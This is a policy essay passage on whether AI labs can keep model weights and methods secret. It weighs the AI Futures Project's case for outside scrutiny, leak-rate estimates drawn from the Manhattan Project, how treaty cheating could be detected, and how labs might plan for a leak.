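### The case for outside scrutiny

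All of these plans leave important decisions to the few people who know enough to make them. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argues that this is the main danger. It predicts that a company that builds AGI will hide it for some months while a few dozen people judge whether it is safe. They might be in a hurry, have a stake in the answer, and hesitate to consult outside experts because each one could leak. They could also use the system to take power.

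The group thinks secrecy would gain little because China would find out anyway. It cites the Manhattan Project, which concealed the bomb from most of Congress but not from Stalin. That comparison supports publishing what a model can do and how its makers judge its safety, but not how they built it. The Soviet Union already knew that the bomb program existed, but stealing technical details still saved it a year or more.

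AI Futures Project wants companies to keep weights away from terrorists but to publish what their internal models can do and a detailed case that those models are safe. It would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers use the models under close monitoring, and let employees criticize the safety case in public.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that when a lab announces a breakthrough, every rival learns which approach works, as happened with reasoning models after OpenAI released its graphs. Giving 10,000 people access would also make distillation easier. Publishing a safety case seems much less risky, although a good one may have to describe some of the training. Independent evaluators who work inside the company could check those parts without making them public. There would be far fewer than 10,000 evaluators, so they would miss more problems, but they would add little to the number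 of people who know how the model was trained.

If secrecy keeps a government from seeing how far ahead its rival is, the government may assume the worst and cut corners on safety. AI Futures Project used to fear that openness would speed up the race, but now believes rivals will go almost as fast as they can anyway. If so, secrecy does little to slow the race, though it could still help the leader stay ahead.

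In *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, Jordan goes further and suggests that easy theft could slow AI development, because nobody would pay to train a model that anyone could steal. So far the evidence is against this. Labs have kept spending more even though free models usually match their products within four to eight months, because a few months of sales can be worth a great deal.

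### Plans that need secrets to get out

Some plans work only if a rival cannot hide what it is doing. An international agreement to limit AI development needs a way to catch cheating. Deterrence through sabotage also depends on detection, because a state can sabotage only a project it knows about. In the standoff that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state refrains from a bid for dominance because the others would sabotage its project.

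The leaks that threaten secret projects help these plans, but human sources are likely to expose a five-year program that 5,000 people know about and to miss a six-month project known to 300. Automation would make detection harder by reducing the number of people a project needs. If a hundred people could finish a forbidden project in eight months, the chance of an insider leak would be below 1% at the middle value of p.

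Inspectors have a great advantage over thieves because they only need to learn that the project exists, which people reveal much more often than the method. The Manhattan Project recorded leak cases at a rate of 4,000 per million people a year. At that rate, the project with 300 people would have a 45% chance of a leak within six months. But many of the Manhattan Project cases were harmless gossip, which might not reach a foreign government or convince it.

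Deterrence also depends on timely detection, since a tip about a six-month project is useless if it arrives in the ninth month. In the January 2025 poll, respondents put the chance that the US government would discover a theft of weights within a month at only 47%.

An agreement would therefore have to rely mainly on things harder to hide than conversations, such as chip purchases, power consumption and data centers. Harris and Harris think chips with tamper-proof monitoring might eventually make verification possible, but that this was still years away in 2025. They also report that none of the national security professionals they consulted took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and cite Russia's violation of a treaty on medium-range missiles. American intelligence did find out about those missiles, so the example illustrates a problem with enforcement more than with detection.

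Harris and Harris's two conclusions are in some tension. If secrets leak from American labs as easily as they believe, a large covert project would also be hard to hide, at least in the United States. China might be better at hiding one, as the poll respondents thought, and American agencies may have fewer sources there. The security measures that protect a lab from spies would also help it deceive inspectors. Governments would have to agree on what inspectors may see, perhaps the number of chips in a building and how heavily they are used, while keeping the weights and code hidden.

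### What one leak would destroy

The plans also differ in how much survives a single leak.

| Plan | Whom it must keep out | For how long | Who would know | Effect of one serious leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in methods | Rival labs and China | Months to two years | Dozens to a few hundred | The lead shrinks as rivals train new models |
| Lead that depends on one model's weights | China above all | Until its successor is ready | Dozens who can copy them | Most of the lead disappears at once |
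| Government project | Foreign states | Several years | Probably thousands | As above, for the whole country's leading work |
| Internal-only model | Everyone outside | Perhaps a year or more | Dozens who can copy it, thousands who use it | Others can run the model, and nobody can recall it |
| Withheld finding | Anyone who might misuse it | Weeks, or until rediscovery | A handful | Protection ends at once |
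| Hidden breach of an agreement | Inspectors and rival states | Months to years | Hundreds or more | Rivals may retaliate or start racing |

A plan that depends on keeping one set of weights from everyone can fail within hours, whereas a lead in methods usually shrinks gradually. A lab with twenty useful techniques can lose one and keep most of its advantage, and a rival needs months to train a model with the technique it learned. A plan that relies on a lead in methods is in trouble only if techniques leak faster than the lab discovers new ones.

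The consequences of a theft also depend heavily on who gets the secret. If China quietly copied a dangerous model, it would have good reason to keep the weights from terrorists, just as the Soviet Union protected the secret of Bletchley Park. The United States would lose its lead, but the model would not be available to everyone. If the thief instead posted the weights online, anyone with the hardware could use them.

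### Planning for a leak

A lab that expected to lose its secrets would treat secrecy as a way to gain time and would use that time early. Suppose a lab has a 12-month lead, 500 people know its methods, p is at its middle value, and outsiders succeed once every two years on average. If the lab saves its safety work for the last three months, it has a 34% chance of losing its secrets in the nine months before that work begins.

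The lab would also build up advantages that a thief cannot copy. Harris and Harris recommend a large reserve of computing power for running finished models. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival can run ten times as many copies of the same model. The reserve would help against a rival state but not against a criminal or terrorist who needs only one copy.

Before training a model with strong hacking abilities, the lab could arrange for software companies to use it first, to find and fix vulnerabilities in their products. It could also decide in advance whom to warn if the weights leaked, and what evidence would justify a warning, since it might never get proof of a leak.

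Even all of this may not be enough for a model that would do irreversible harm in the wrong hands. The safest course is to delay training it until the lab can protect it. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security. A lab can manage a delay of a few weeks, but *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. A lab that starts that work only when it is ready to train the model would have to either wait years or train it without that protection.
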